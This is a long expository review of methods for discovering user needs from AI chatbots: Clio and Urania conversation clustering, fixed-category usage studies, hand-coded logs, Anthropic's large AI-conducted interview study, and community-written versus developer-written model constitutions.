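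The privacy test used a sample of 5,000 conversations, although a table in the paper lists 25,000. A Claude model rated the text at each stage from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could not identify anyone). About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the final group descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. The rating model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. The results are therefore good evidence that Clio rarely reveals private information by accident, but much weaker evidence about what happens when someone tries to extract it.

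Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the computing for a run of 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. The first reading of the conversations accounts for $45 of this, including about $25 for the text itself, so doubling the length of the conversations would raise the total by about half. Staff time is probably the larger expense. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's researchers helped the outside teams revise their questions and checked every group by hand before sharing it, and the company called the project slow and resource intensive.

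### A mathematical guarantee and its price

Some researchers doubt that instructions to language models can protect privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations and concluded that even several layers of protection together do not adequately protect users against a deliberate attack. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attack on the real system is possible but considers it "far out of proportion to the reward".

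Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the groups it was about to publish. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit doesn't rule out the attack they describe. This seems right, since the specialists worked only from the finished groups. After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. That will protect people better but remove more of the rare uses.

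The alternative is a system whose protection doesn't depend on a model following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built one at Google using differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta$$

D and D′ are two logs that differ by one conversation, M is the whole procedure, and E is any set of possible results. When ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are small, the published list would look nearly the same with or without the mole conversation, so nobody could learn much about that conversation from the list. The guarantee covers single conversations, so someone who raises the same subject in 50 conversations has less protection.

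To achieve this, Urania adds random noise to the positions of the group centers and to the group sizes, and drops groups that look too small. A model then reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the title, so that model has no private details from the conversations to repeat.

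Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on the same public conversations and measured what share of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's results.

| Privacy setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
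| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. Between the very low and low settings, it fell by only 11%, while the share of topics fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which.

The settings that keep the most topics give very weak privacy guarantees. Group sizes add another 1 to ε, so the total is at least 16 at the very low setting. One conversation could then change the probability of a result by a factor of e¹⁶, or nearly nine million. At the high setting, the total is at least 4, which gives a factor of about 55. These are worst cases, and the real risk may be far smaller. Still, a developer can't get both a strong guarantee and a detailed list from this version of the method.

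Titles also become vaguer. When someone asked whether the model spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not among its keywords. A developer reading Urania's title would not learn that users want to know which languages the model speaks.

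Google researchers have since used Urania to study image-generation prompts. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes it as among the best at extracting insights and notes that evaluators preferred its summaries. Those evaluators were language models, which chose Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. When a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suggest that human judges might notice the loss of detail more than the models did. *SHIP* (2026) compares Urania with four other methods that offer a formal guarantee.

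### Sorting conversations into ready-made categories

Developers can also write the categories first and have a model sort conversations into them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025), the best-known study of this kind, used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Language models labeled the messages, so the researchers did not have to read them. One label assigned each message one of 24 topics, grouped under seven headings. Others recorded whether the message was related to work, and whether the user was asking for information, having the model do something, or expressing a feeling.

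Chatterji and colleagues labeled individual messages, whereas Clio labels whole conversations. Many people use one long ChatGPT conversation for many topics, so a single label would hide most of what they ask. But a message like "and if it bleeds?" is hard to label without context, so the researchers also gave the labeling model up to ten earlier messages.

Three categories (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) covered nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. In Clio's earlier analysis of Claude conversations, web and mobile app development alone accounted for over 10%, but Claude and ChatGPT have different users.

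To check the labels, the researchers compared them with human judgments of messages from WildChat. A critic, in Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, objects that they used only 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed with each other. That averages about 21 conversations for each of the seven headings, and rare topics would have had far fewer. This is enough to show that the labels are broadly sensible, but not how accurate they are for a small category. The critic would have divided use by the role the model plays, such as adviser, companion or teacher. That list would be equally reasonable and would give different results.

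The Anthropic Economic Index borrows its categories from labor statistics. Liu and colleagues note that its first study, by Handa and colleagues (2025), applied Clio to more than four million conversations to find out which economic tasks people used Claude for. Handa and colleagues took the tasks from O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 tasks. That is too many to give a model at once, so they arranged the tasks in a tree and had Claude work down from broad groups to a single task. Economists can then compare the results with data on wages and employment for the same occupations.

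Both studies sort real conversations into categories that the researchers chose beforehand, which can hide details of what people were asking for. In the ChatGPT study, the mole question would probably fall into a category for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, along with workout plans. In the Economic Index, the closest match might be a physician's task of examining patients, although the woman asking is neither a physician nor at work.

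The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reports that journalists at the *Washington Post* categorized a random sample of 458 WildChat queries and classed 7% as coding. Clio's analysis of WildChat and the similar LMSYS collection put coding at 15% to 25% of conversations. With 458 queries, chance would usually shift the *Post*'s figure by only about two percentage points, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in what each team sampled and what it counted as coding.

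Fixed categories are better than clusters for measuring change, because "writing" means the same thing every month. OpenAI now regularly publishes figures of this kind, although its *Data Dictionary* cautions that some, such as topic shares for individual states, rest on relatively little data. A fixed list can also show that hardly anyone uses a model for a particular task, whereas a cluster may be missing only because the privacy rules removed it.

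Clustering has the advantage when nobody would have thought of the category. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for harmless conversations that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged, and found groups about improving résumés and about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. An expert listing a safety filter's likely mistakes could easily have missed the Dungeons & Dragons group. Anthropic can act on such findings without training on the conversations themselves. Willison quotes the company as saying that it looks at the topics and hires people to write new training examples about them.

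Anthropic now recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and open-ended clusters to find out what each category contains. For example, a developer could count health questions with a fixed label and then cluster only those, which might separate questions about moles from questions about workout plans.

### What the log leaves out

Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's results as leads that need checking before anyone bases a decision on them. Some limits, such as summaries that miss sarcasm, might ease as models improve, but others will remain. Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it will miss a single case of extreme misuse, and its failure to find a behavior doesn't prove that the behavior is absent. It also covers only Claude users. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* points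 out that the ChatGPT study excludes business accounts, people under 18 and anyone who was not logged in.

A log also doesn't show what the user does after the conversation. If the woman with the mole stops typing after one answer, she may have booked an appointment, decided not to worry or given up on the model. Clio would record the same request in each case, so a developer can't tell from the group whether the answers helped.

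Clio also cannot reliably identify why people ask. A developer could add the facet question "Why does the user want this?", and the model would give a reason for every conversation. That reason might well be correct if the user has explained her situation, but if she has typed only one line about a mole, it would be a guess. Clio would still group it with the other answers as if she had stated it.

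## How do interviews and hand coding turn people's words into a list of needs?

Users rarely type their reasons for consulting a chatbot, but an interviewer can ask about them. If a woman says she asked a chatbot whether her mole looked dangerous, the interviewer can ask what she was trying to decide and why she didn't call her doctor. Researchers still have to turn her answers into a need that a developer can add to a list.

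### How a semi-structured interview works

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares a guide of core questions but makes up many of the follow-up questions, called probes, during the conversation. The core questions make people's answers comparable, and the probes let the researcher pursue something unexpected.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, used a guide of this kind to study how university students seek help. The first part covered a time when the student needed help and got it, and the second a time when the student needed help but didn't ask. Each part had six open questions, with suggested probes, that moved from what happened to how the student felt and then to general reflections. The second part covers needs that never became requests, which a usage log can't contain.

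Interviewers had instructions to ask one question at a time, withhold judgment and avoid leading questions. "Were you worried it was cancer?" is a leading question, because someone who was mainly worried about the cost of an appointment could easily say yes. Asking "What was going through your mind?" lets that person mention the cost.

### From a sentence to a need

The usual way of coding such answers comes from grounded theory, a bottom-up approach that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in the 1960s. Suppose three people say the following about a chatbot (the quotations are invented):

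| What the person said | Open code |
|---|---|
| "I'd told it I'd already seen my doctor, and it told me to see a doctor." | Suggests a step already taken |
| "I paste in my whole lease first, or I get the rules for some other country." | Gives background to avoid a generic answer |
| "I said I was vegetarian, and three messages later there was chicken in the meal plan." | Loses a fact given earlier |

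The labels on the right are open codes. They stay close to what each person said because the researcher doesn't yet know which differences matter.

The researcher then compares each new passage with those already coded, a step called constant comparison. The patient and the vegetarian both gave the chatbot a fact that it ignored in its answer. The tenant has avoided that problem lately only by doing extra work. The researcher can therefore merge the three codes into one category that names a need, "get an answer that fits the circumstances I have described", although nobody asked for it in those words.

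The wording of the open codes affects the result. If the researcher had labeled the first sentence "unwanted medical warning", it might have ended up among complaints about excessive caution. Both labels fit the sentence, but a follow-up question such as "What would you have liked it to say?" could show which one matches the person's need.

Next, the researcher writes the category into a codebook, so that other people can apply it in the same way:

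- **Name:** Fit to stated circumstances.
- **Definition:** The person wants answers to take account of facts they have already given.
- **Use it when:** An answer ignores or forgets such a fact, or the person does extra work to prevent this.
- **Don't use it when:** The person never gave the fact.

The researcher checks the entry against later interviews. Suppose a man complains that the chatbot asked four questions about his kitchen before giving him a recipe for rice. His complaint doesn't fit the definition, so the researcher adds a code for people who don't want to answer irrelevant questions. The two codes are more useful to a developer together than separately, because a developer who had only the first could build a model that questions everyone at length.

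The researcher stops interviewing at saturation, when further interviews add no new codes. Saturation comes sooner when the codes are broad. A single code for "wants good answers" would be saturated after one interview, but a codebook with separate codes for forgotten diets and forgotten appointments might never be. Saturation also depends on who takes part, so interviews with 30 students could reach it without anyone mentioning the care of an elderly parent.

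### Reading a log by hand

Researchers can code any text this way, including usage logs. Developers can choose the source of the text and the method of analysis separately, so they can have people read logs or have software sort interviews.

Shelby and colleagues coded logs by hand. Three researchers began with 200 random conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT. All three coded the same 50 to make their labels consistent, and they divided up the rest. They noted which verbs people used, how ambiguous the requests were and whether anything was unexpected. The three then coded another 200 conversations, and Shelby coded 499 more, for a total of 899.

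Among the rare kinds of request that they then added from published research was the "tip of the tongue" search, in which someone remembers a film but not its title. They took individual categories from earlier taxonomies without adopting any of them whole. Then they grouped the codes by hand and revised the groups at weekly meetings. Between the six modes and the 57 request types, the finished taxonomy has a middle level of 14 strategies:

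| Mode | Strategies | Example of a request type |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Retrieval, discovery | Asking for a single fact |
| Information processing and synthesis | Clarification, distillation, analysis | Asking for a summary |
| Procedural guidance and execution | Guidance, execution | Asking whether a plan is feasible |
| Content creation and transformation | Generation, modification | Asking for a translation |
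| Social interaction | Sociability, shared understanding | Expressing an emotion |
| Meta-conversation | System management, conversation management, communicative status | Giving the model a persona |

One message can have several labels, so the taxonomy keeps details that a single title would lose. In one conversation, a user with a job asks about retaking the college entrance exam to study medicine. When the model lists some universities, the user replies that they are too famous, admits to being afraid of not getting in, and asks for ordinary ones. Shelby and colleagues labeled this message as feedback on the model's answer, an expression of emotion and a request for recommendations, whereas a cluster title such as "Recommend medical schools" would cover only the request.

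Even so, the labels don't show whether this user most needed a plan, reassurance or a reason to stay in the job. They also don't show how a model should respond. In another conversation, a user asks three times for malicious software, and each request has the same label, "functional content generation", as a request for a harmless script.

The team checked 294 fresh conversations, found no new mode or strategy, and took this as confirmation of saturation. Those conversations were in 21 languages, so the broad categories seem to work outside English, although the team relied on machine translation. But Shelby, who labeled the conversations, had helped write the definitions, and someone else might have found messages that didn't fit. The claim of saturation also covers only the modes and strategies, not the 57 request types, where a new need would be more likely to show up.

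The team didn't calculate inter-rater reliability, which measures how often people who label the same text separately agree. They considered the coding exploratory and settled disagreements through discussion. That is reasonable while researchers are still looking for categories, since a disagreement may reveal a useful distinction. But it means nobody knows how consistently other people could apply the finished list. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that some boundaries between categories are subjective. For example, they treat a request for "fantastic compliment examples for girls" as asking for examples, but another reader could call it creative writing.

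Shelby and colleagues read nearly 1,200 conversations by hand, even though software could group a million, partly because they expect machine-made categories to be brittle. A company that had to rebuild its taxonomy for each product couldn't compare its products. They also think models can miss patterns that take interpretation to see, such as users giving the model a persona.

The point about comparison is good, because two sets of clusters rarely have matching titles. The point about interpretation is less certain. A system like Clio can look for personas if an analyst writes a question about them, so people may be needed mainly to notice that the question is worth asking. Shelby and colleagues didn't have a model build a taxonomy from the same conversations, so their study doesn't measure how brittle the result would have been. Their list may also need revision as products change. It has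 one request type, "autonomous task completion", for every task a model carries out in the outside world, such as ordering a pizza or booking a flight. A developer whose product mainly does such tasks would have to divide that type further.

### Interviewing 80,508 people in a week

Interviews take even more staff time than reading logs, so researchers have usually interviewed small numbers of people. A language model can conduct many interviews at once. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants also had the convenience of speaking to the AI interviewer on their own devices, in a language they chose, without making an appointment.

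Anthropic has run by far the largest study of this kind. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. It had first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

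The interviewer asked everyone the same core questions and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. It first asked what they had last used a chatbot for. Then it asked what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", whether AI had ever taken a step toward that, and how AI might develop in ways contrary to what they valued.

People revealed the most when asked what their wish would make possible. Many began by talking about productivity and then gave another reason for wanting it. Some wanted to automate their email so they could spend more time with their families. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A usage log would contain this worker's tasks but probably no mention of their mother.

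Claude then sorted the answers into categories. It assigned each person one main wish but as many worries as they had expressed, 2.3 on average. These were the most common:

| Wish | Share | Worry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Life management | 13.5% | Loss of autonomy | 21.9% |
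| Time freedom | 11.1% | Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Lack of governance | 14.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |

These shares depend heavily on the rules for labeling. Time freedom was the main wish of 11% of people, but Anthropic found that 50% discussed saving time as a benefit somewhere in the interview. Counting mentions anywhere in the interview similarly raised the share for unreliability from 27% to 37%. A developer who looked only at the main wishes could conclude that few users care about saving time.

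One participant wrote in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, that the findings are about what you'd expect. That is fair for the broad categories. Like "ease of use", "professional excellence" is too general for a developer to know what to change. Many of the worries are about AI as a whole, such as its effect on jobs or the need for new laws, and changing how a model answers questions wouldn't resolve them. Some of the less common worries are more useful for writing criteria. About 12% of people thought AI was too restricted, and about 11% worried that it was too agreeable. Simply making a model more permissive might please the first group and alarm the second.

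Interviews can also show which wishes and worries occur in the same person. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A developer who knew only that they wanted support might make the model as comforting as possible, which some of these people fear.

The questions may have encouraged such pairings, because they asked for a wish first and then for developments that would go against it. Anthropic replies that the pairings it studied would then be about equally strong, but they ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the expected rate. This is good evidence that the questions don't fully explain the pairings, though they could still have strengthened all of them.

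A person who doesn't mention a subject may still have a need there. In a second analysis, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude could infer career stage from passing remarks for only about half of the people. It found no clear indication of how AI had affected productivity in 42% of cases. Anthropic cautions that such inferences could be wrong and recommends confirming the findings with surveys that ask directly.

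The interviewer's opening message probably led some people to leave needs out. In *Anthropic Research Study*, a transcript that one participant posted online, the interviewer asks people not to share anything private, such as health details. This protects them, but someone who had asked an AI model about a mole might then have talked about something else. Participants also all had personal Claude accounts and chose to respond, so they were unlikely to include people who had tried AI and found it useless.

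### Can a model interview its own users?

Several qualitative researchers objected to the study. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue that an AI interviewer can produce qualitative data but can't carry out qualitative inquiry. A human interviewer responds to tone and demeanor as well as words, and may change the questions as the study proceeds. Who the interviewer is also affects what people reveal. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may find it easier to discuss debt with a person from a similar background. Human researchers can consider how their own background shapes the results and tell readers, which Cotter and colleagues think a model cannot do.

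For a developer who wants a list of needs, the objection about changing the questions matters much more than whether the study should be called "qualitative". Thorpe's *We need to build a qualitative renaissance* describes the controversy over that word among market researchers. In grounded research, an unexpected answer in the tenth interview can lead to a new core question in the eleventh. Anthropic asked the same core questions throughout the week, so it could follow up a surprise only with the person who raised it, or in a later study. It has planned a later study on whether Claude improves people's lives over time.

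The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* points out that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study. Some participants treated it as the Claude they already knew. A user in South Korea, describing how they had lost a friend, said they should have talked to the friend and "not you". People may soften their criticism of an AI when they are talking to it. But this user was describing serious harm, and thousands of others complained about errors and flattery, so the setting didn't prevent criticism.

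A probe may also create part of the need it uncovers. If an interviewer asks what automating email would make possible, most people will come up with something, even if they had never thought of it before. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) reports an experiment in which people gave more detailed political answers to an AI interviewer than to a survey, but explaining their reasons seemed to polarize their opinions slightly. The wish for family time may well be sincere, but fewer people might have mentioned it without the probe.

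Claude also labeled the answers and picked out quotations, though people reviewed the quotations before publication. If Claude tends to misunderstand a certain kind of remark, it could ask a poor follow-up question and then mislabel the reply, and the totals would not reveal the problem. Outside evidence on models as readers of interviews has improved. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, 2023) found that models and people agreed poorly when they rated the quality of answers. For *InterviewPlayground* (2026), three experienced researchers rated 100 interview excerpts, and a Gemini model agreed with their typical rating about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately. When the model and the researchers listed the topics relevant to each excerpt, the overlap averaged 0.69, the same as for two lists of 11 topics with nine in common.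 Neither study tested the categories that Anthropic used.

The founder of an AI platform for qualitative research, who has a commercial interest in such tools, defends them in Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, which responds to an earlier open letter, not to Cotter and colleagues. The founder says that thousands of researchers use AI carefully and don't expect it to make meaning for them. Anthropic gave AI a larger role than the one the founder defends. Its researchers wrote the core questions and interpreted the totals, but they used Claude to interpret what each person had meant.

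### How AI interviewers compare with people

Guven and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers by randomly assigning 41 students to a typed interview with either an AI system or one of two people who had some training but were not experts. The AI interviewer ran on a small open model with seven billion parameters, far weaker than the models companies now sell.

| Average | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
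|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI interviewer collected more text because it took about three seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers took 39. The small difference in specificity could easily be due to chance, but with so few students, Guven and colleagues can't rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. An advantage that large would matter for a list of needs, because researchers use the details of a particular experience to tell one need from another.

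On the first day of interviews, the AI interviewer repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. Later, five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer skipped questions, 22 times in all, while nobody with a human interviewer skipped any. The students may have found the follow-up questions repetitive or felt freer to refuse a machine.

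*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared five interviews about politics conducted by GPT-4 with six conducted by students, and counted every breach of the interview guidelines. The totals were similar, at 72 per AI interview and 64 per human one, but the kinds of breach differed. Students accounted for most of the failures to check their understanding by restating an answer, and they suggested answers more often. GPT-4 sometimes praised people's answers, and it accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on something surprising or unclear. Failing to follow up is probably the most serious mistake in a search for needs, because surprising answers are the most likely to reveal an unlisted need.

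People gave GPT-4 longer answers than they gave student interviewers, averaging about 52 words against 33, but raters found them less specific, at 3.1 against 3.6 out of 5. The study was tiny, and people spoke to the students but mostly typed to GPT-4. Still, Guven and colleagues also found that answers were longer and slightly less specific, so the length of a transcript isn't a reliable measure of what it contains.

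A newer model doesn't necessarily interview better. A later study also called *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) used AI systems to interview 571 people in Germany about migration. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the study began, but in trials it lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long. The team therefore kept the older GPT-4o for its typed interviews. They had written their instructions for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 might have done well with different ones. A developer who repeats a study each year would need to test the interviewer again whenever the model changes.

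Most of these measures describe individual answers, but a developer cares more about the themes an analyst can draw from those answers. In *MimiTalk*, Liu and Yu (2025) studied their own interviewing tool. Ten researchers took part in both human and AI interviews, and Liu and Yu analyzed the transcripts without knowing which were which. The AI interviews brought out technical points and more candid remarks on sensitive subjects such as academic dishonesty, while the human interviews captured more about culture and emotion. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes a comparison of AI interviews with interviews by five trained social scientists. The AI interviews were more consistent, but the human moderators reached a deeper understanding because they adjusted their language and questions to each person.

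## Do the people affected write the same rules as developers?

Interviewers can find out what people need from a model, but a company's staff usually decide how the model should respond. A few research teams have asked people outside the companies which rules a chatbot should follow and compared their answers with the rules developers wrote. The two sets differ, partly because of how the researchers asked.

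### How focus groups produced 38 rules

In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe eight online focus groups they held between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants lived in the United States and came from four groups with a history of marginalization: 12 joined as women, 9 as Latino or Latina, 11 as African Americans and 12 as Southeast Asians. Each session lasted 90 minutes and included four to six people from one group. Participants received $150 each.

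The researchers wanted people to react to a chatbot's answers instead of discussing abstract principles. They first asked experts on hateful speech, including journalists and civil rights lawyers, to list the stereotypes and hostile language each group faces. A DeepMind language model then played both user and chatbot to produce hundreds of conversations on each theme. The researchers picked six to ten conversations for each session, leaving out any that were obviously harmless or very offensive because they wanted borderline cases that people would argue about.

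In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a doctorate. The chatbot first says the engineer would probably be eligible, then changes its answer, saying that someone with five years in industry is "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants rated each conversation for appropriateness on a seven-point scale, discussed it with a moderator and rated it again. One said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't judge the engineer's case and suggested where to get an answer. Another worried that a careless answer about money could discourage someone from applying.

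Two of the researchers turned such comments into rules. When a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgmental toward the user. They first worked separately, then kept every rule that either had found. After merging similar rules from different sessions, they had 38. Outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

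The participants supplied the judgments and the reasons, but experts supplied the themes, and DeepMind's researchers chose the conversations and wrote the rules. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory. Participants had some influence over the subjects, because the moderator asked each group in its first session which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second.

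### How the rules differed

Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with those that developers had published for three models: 57 for Claude, 23 for DeepMind's Sparrow and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one, so the 38 community rules received 47 labels. The table shows each category's share of the labels in each ruleset, leaving out two categories about politeness and formality.

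| Category | Community | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Defers to humanity | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

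All 11 of the Llama 2 rules were at least partly about avoiding harm. The community rules were more often about treating people and cultures evenly, giving sources, explaining the context and not making assumptions about the user. For example, a chatbot told a user that African Americans are underrepresented in technology because they have less access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct", but said it ignored that state administrations don't provide Black schools with the same services.

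Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted. Anthropic's list has repeated rules (the word "harmless" appears six times), whereas Bergman and colleagues merged rules with the same meaning. Merging duplicates in Claude's rules would probably have lowered the share about harm. The categories also overlap. The researchers put a community rule against racial and religious prejudice under impartiality, but their definition of respect for human rights includes freedom from discrimination. The same concern could therefore count as impartiality in one ruleset and as human rights in another.

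The source of Claude's rules also helps explain why so many were about human rights. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic assembled its 2023 constitution from authoritative documents, including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the Sparrow rules. By contrast, a person reacting to a bad answer about scholarships is unlikely to describe the problem in terms of rights.

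The participants may also have cared about subjects they didn't mention. They judged conversations that the researchers had selected around offensive speech about the participants' own groups. They didn't see a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, reveal someone's medical records or try to gain power over people, so they had little reason to propose rules about these things. The researchers had also removed the most offensive conversations, which would probably have prompted more rules against harm.

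A later study suggests that people value safety when they see it on a list. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked participants to compare two constitutions that researchers had generated from human input. The first drew on people's stated reasons and values, and one participant described the second as more focused on style. Participants gave 102 responses about which constitution they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI in general. All 70 responses that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favored the first constitution. Twenty responses favored the second, half of them because the participant expected more direct answers. The study was small and participants judged documents rather than a model's behavior, but the result is a good reason not to read the 10.6% in the table as a measure of how much people care about harm.

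The community rules are better evidence of what people want than of what they don't want. The researchers built the conversations from themes of hateful speech, yet participants spent much of their time asking for facts, context and fewer assumptions. Few of the developers' rules covered these requests. A developer could reasonably add rules that do, without removing any about weapons or privacy.

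The differences between the four groups are harder to interpret. Impartiality accounted for 24% of the labels on rules from the Latino and Latina sessions and 14% of those from the women's sessions, but those are only five labels and three. The groups also discussed different conversations. Some rules do seem to depend on who took part, such as the Latino and Latina participants' rule against calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens".

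### A constitution by public vote

Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the community rules, so they could not tell whether the rules would change its behavior much. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, tested a different set of public rules in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The sample was roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants could propose rules or vote on existing ones on Polis, an online platform for gathering opinions from large groups.

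He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, put the totals at more than 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. That is about 35 votes per person, so most people voted on only a small part of the list. The platform's software divided the voters into two opinion groups, one of 708 people and one of 386, according to how they had voted. The researchers then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

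$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here s is a statement, g is one of the opinion groups, and P is the probability that a member of the group agrees with the statement. If 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, its score would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The cutoff for inclusion in the constitution was about 0.723, so even that statement would have narrowly missed it.

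*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. This is true in that people who disagreed with a principle would still have to use a model trained on it. But a statement needed much more than a majority to score well. If everyone in the larger group supported a statement and everyone in the smaller group opposed it, it would have the support of nearly two-thirds of the voters but score zero.

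The drawback of such a strict standard is that it removes the questions on which people most need a decision. He and colleagues cite two participants' proposals as an example of conflicting principles. One participant proposed that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and the other that developers should not train it on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). A high cutoff can keep a disputed statement out of the constitution, but users will still ask the model about the subject.

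The researchers made the public constitution the same length as Anthropic's own, partly to avoid problems in training. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's version and took the 95 public ideas with the highest scores. They merged duplicates by hand and reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

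He and colleagues object that some of the principles, such as "Choose the response that is most worthwhile", are too vague to guide a model. They make a similar complaint about a principle from Anthropic's researchers, which favors the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Experts as well as the public therefore write vague principles, though experts who write rules for a living have more chances to test and revise them.

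About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also described good behavior to encourage more often than bad behavior to avoid. DeepMind's focus groups also asked for impartiality, but the public constitution's participants were a cross-section of Americans who proposed rules without seeing any examples of a chatbot's behavior. This makes it less likely that the focus groups asked for impartiality only because of the conversations they saw. However, both projects took place in the United States and compared the results with the same Anthropic rules, so they provide little evidence of what people elsewhere would choose.

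### What changed when a model followed the public's rules

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution had a barely significant lead, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test, and the difference was relatively large for disability.

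The two models also handled controversial questions differently. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the other refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the model with the public constitution seemed to refuse more often. The researchers think both behaviors may come from that constitution's emphasis on objectivity, which would favor stating evidence where it exists and staying out of matters of opinion. Some voters who supported "unbiased" answers may not have wanted the refusals.

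*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) concludes that Anthropic proved that participatory constitution-making is technically feasible. The experiment supports that conclusion, since the public's rules did not obviously damage the model's abilities. But the researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, so they couldn't tell whether the public got the behavior it had voted for. They also left the model to decide how to resolve conflicts between principles.

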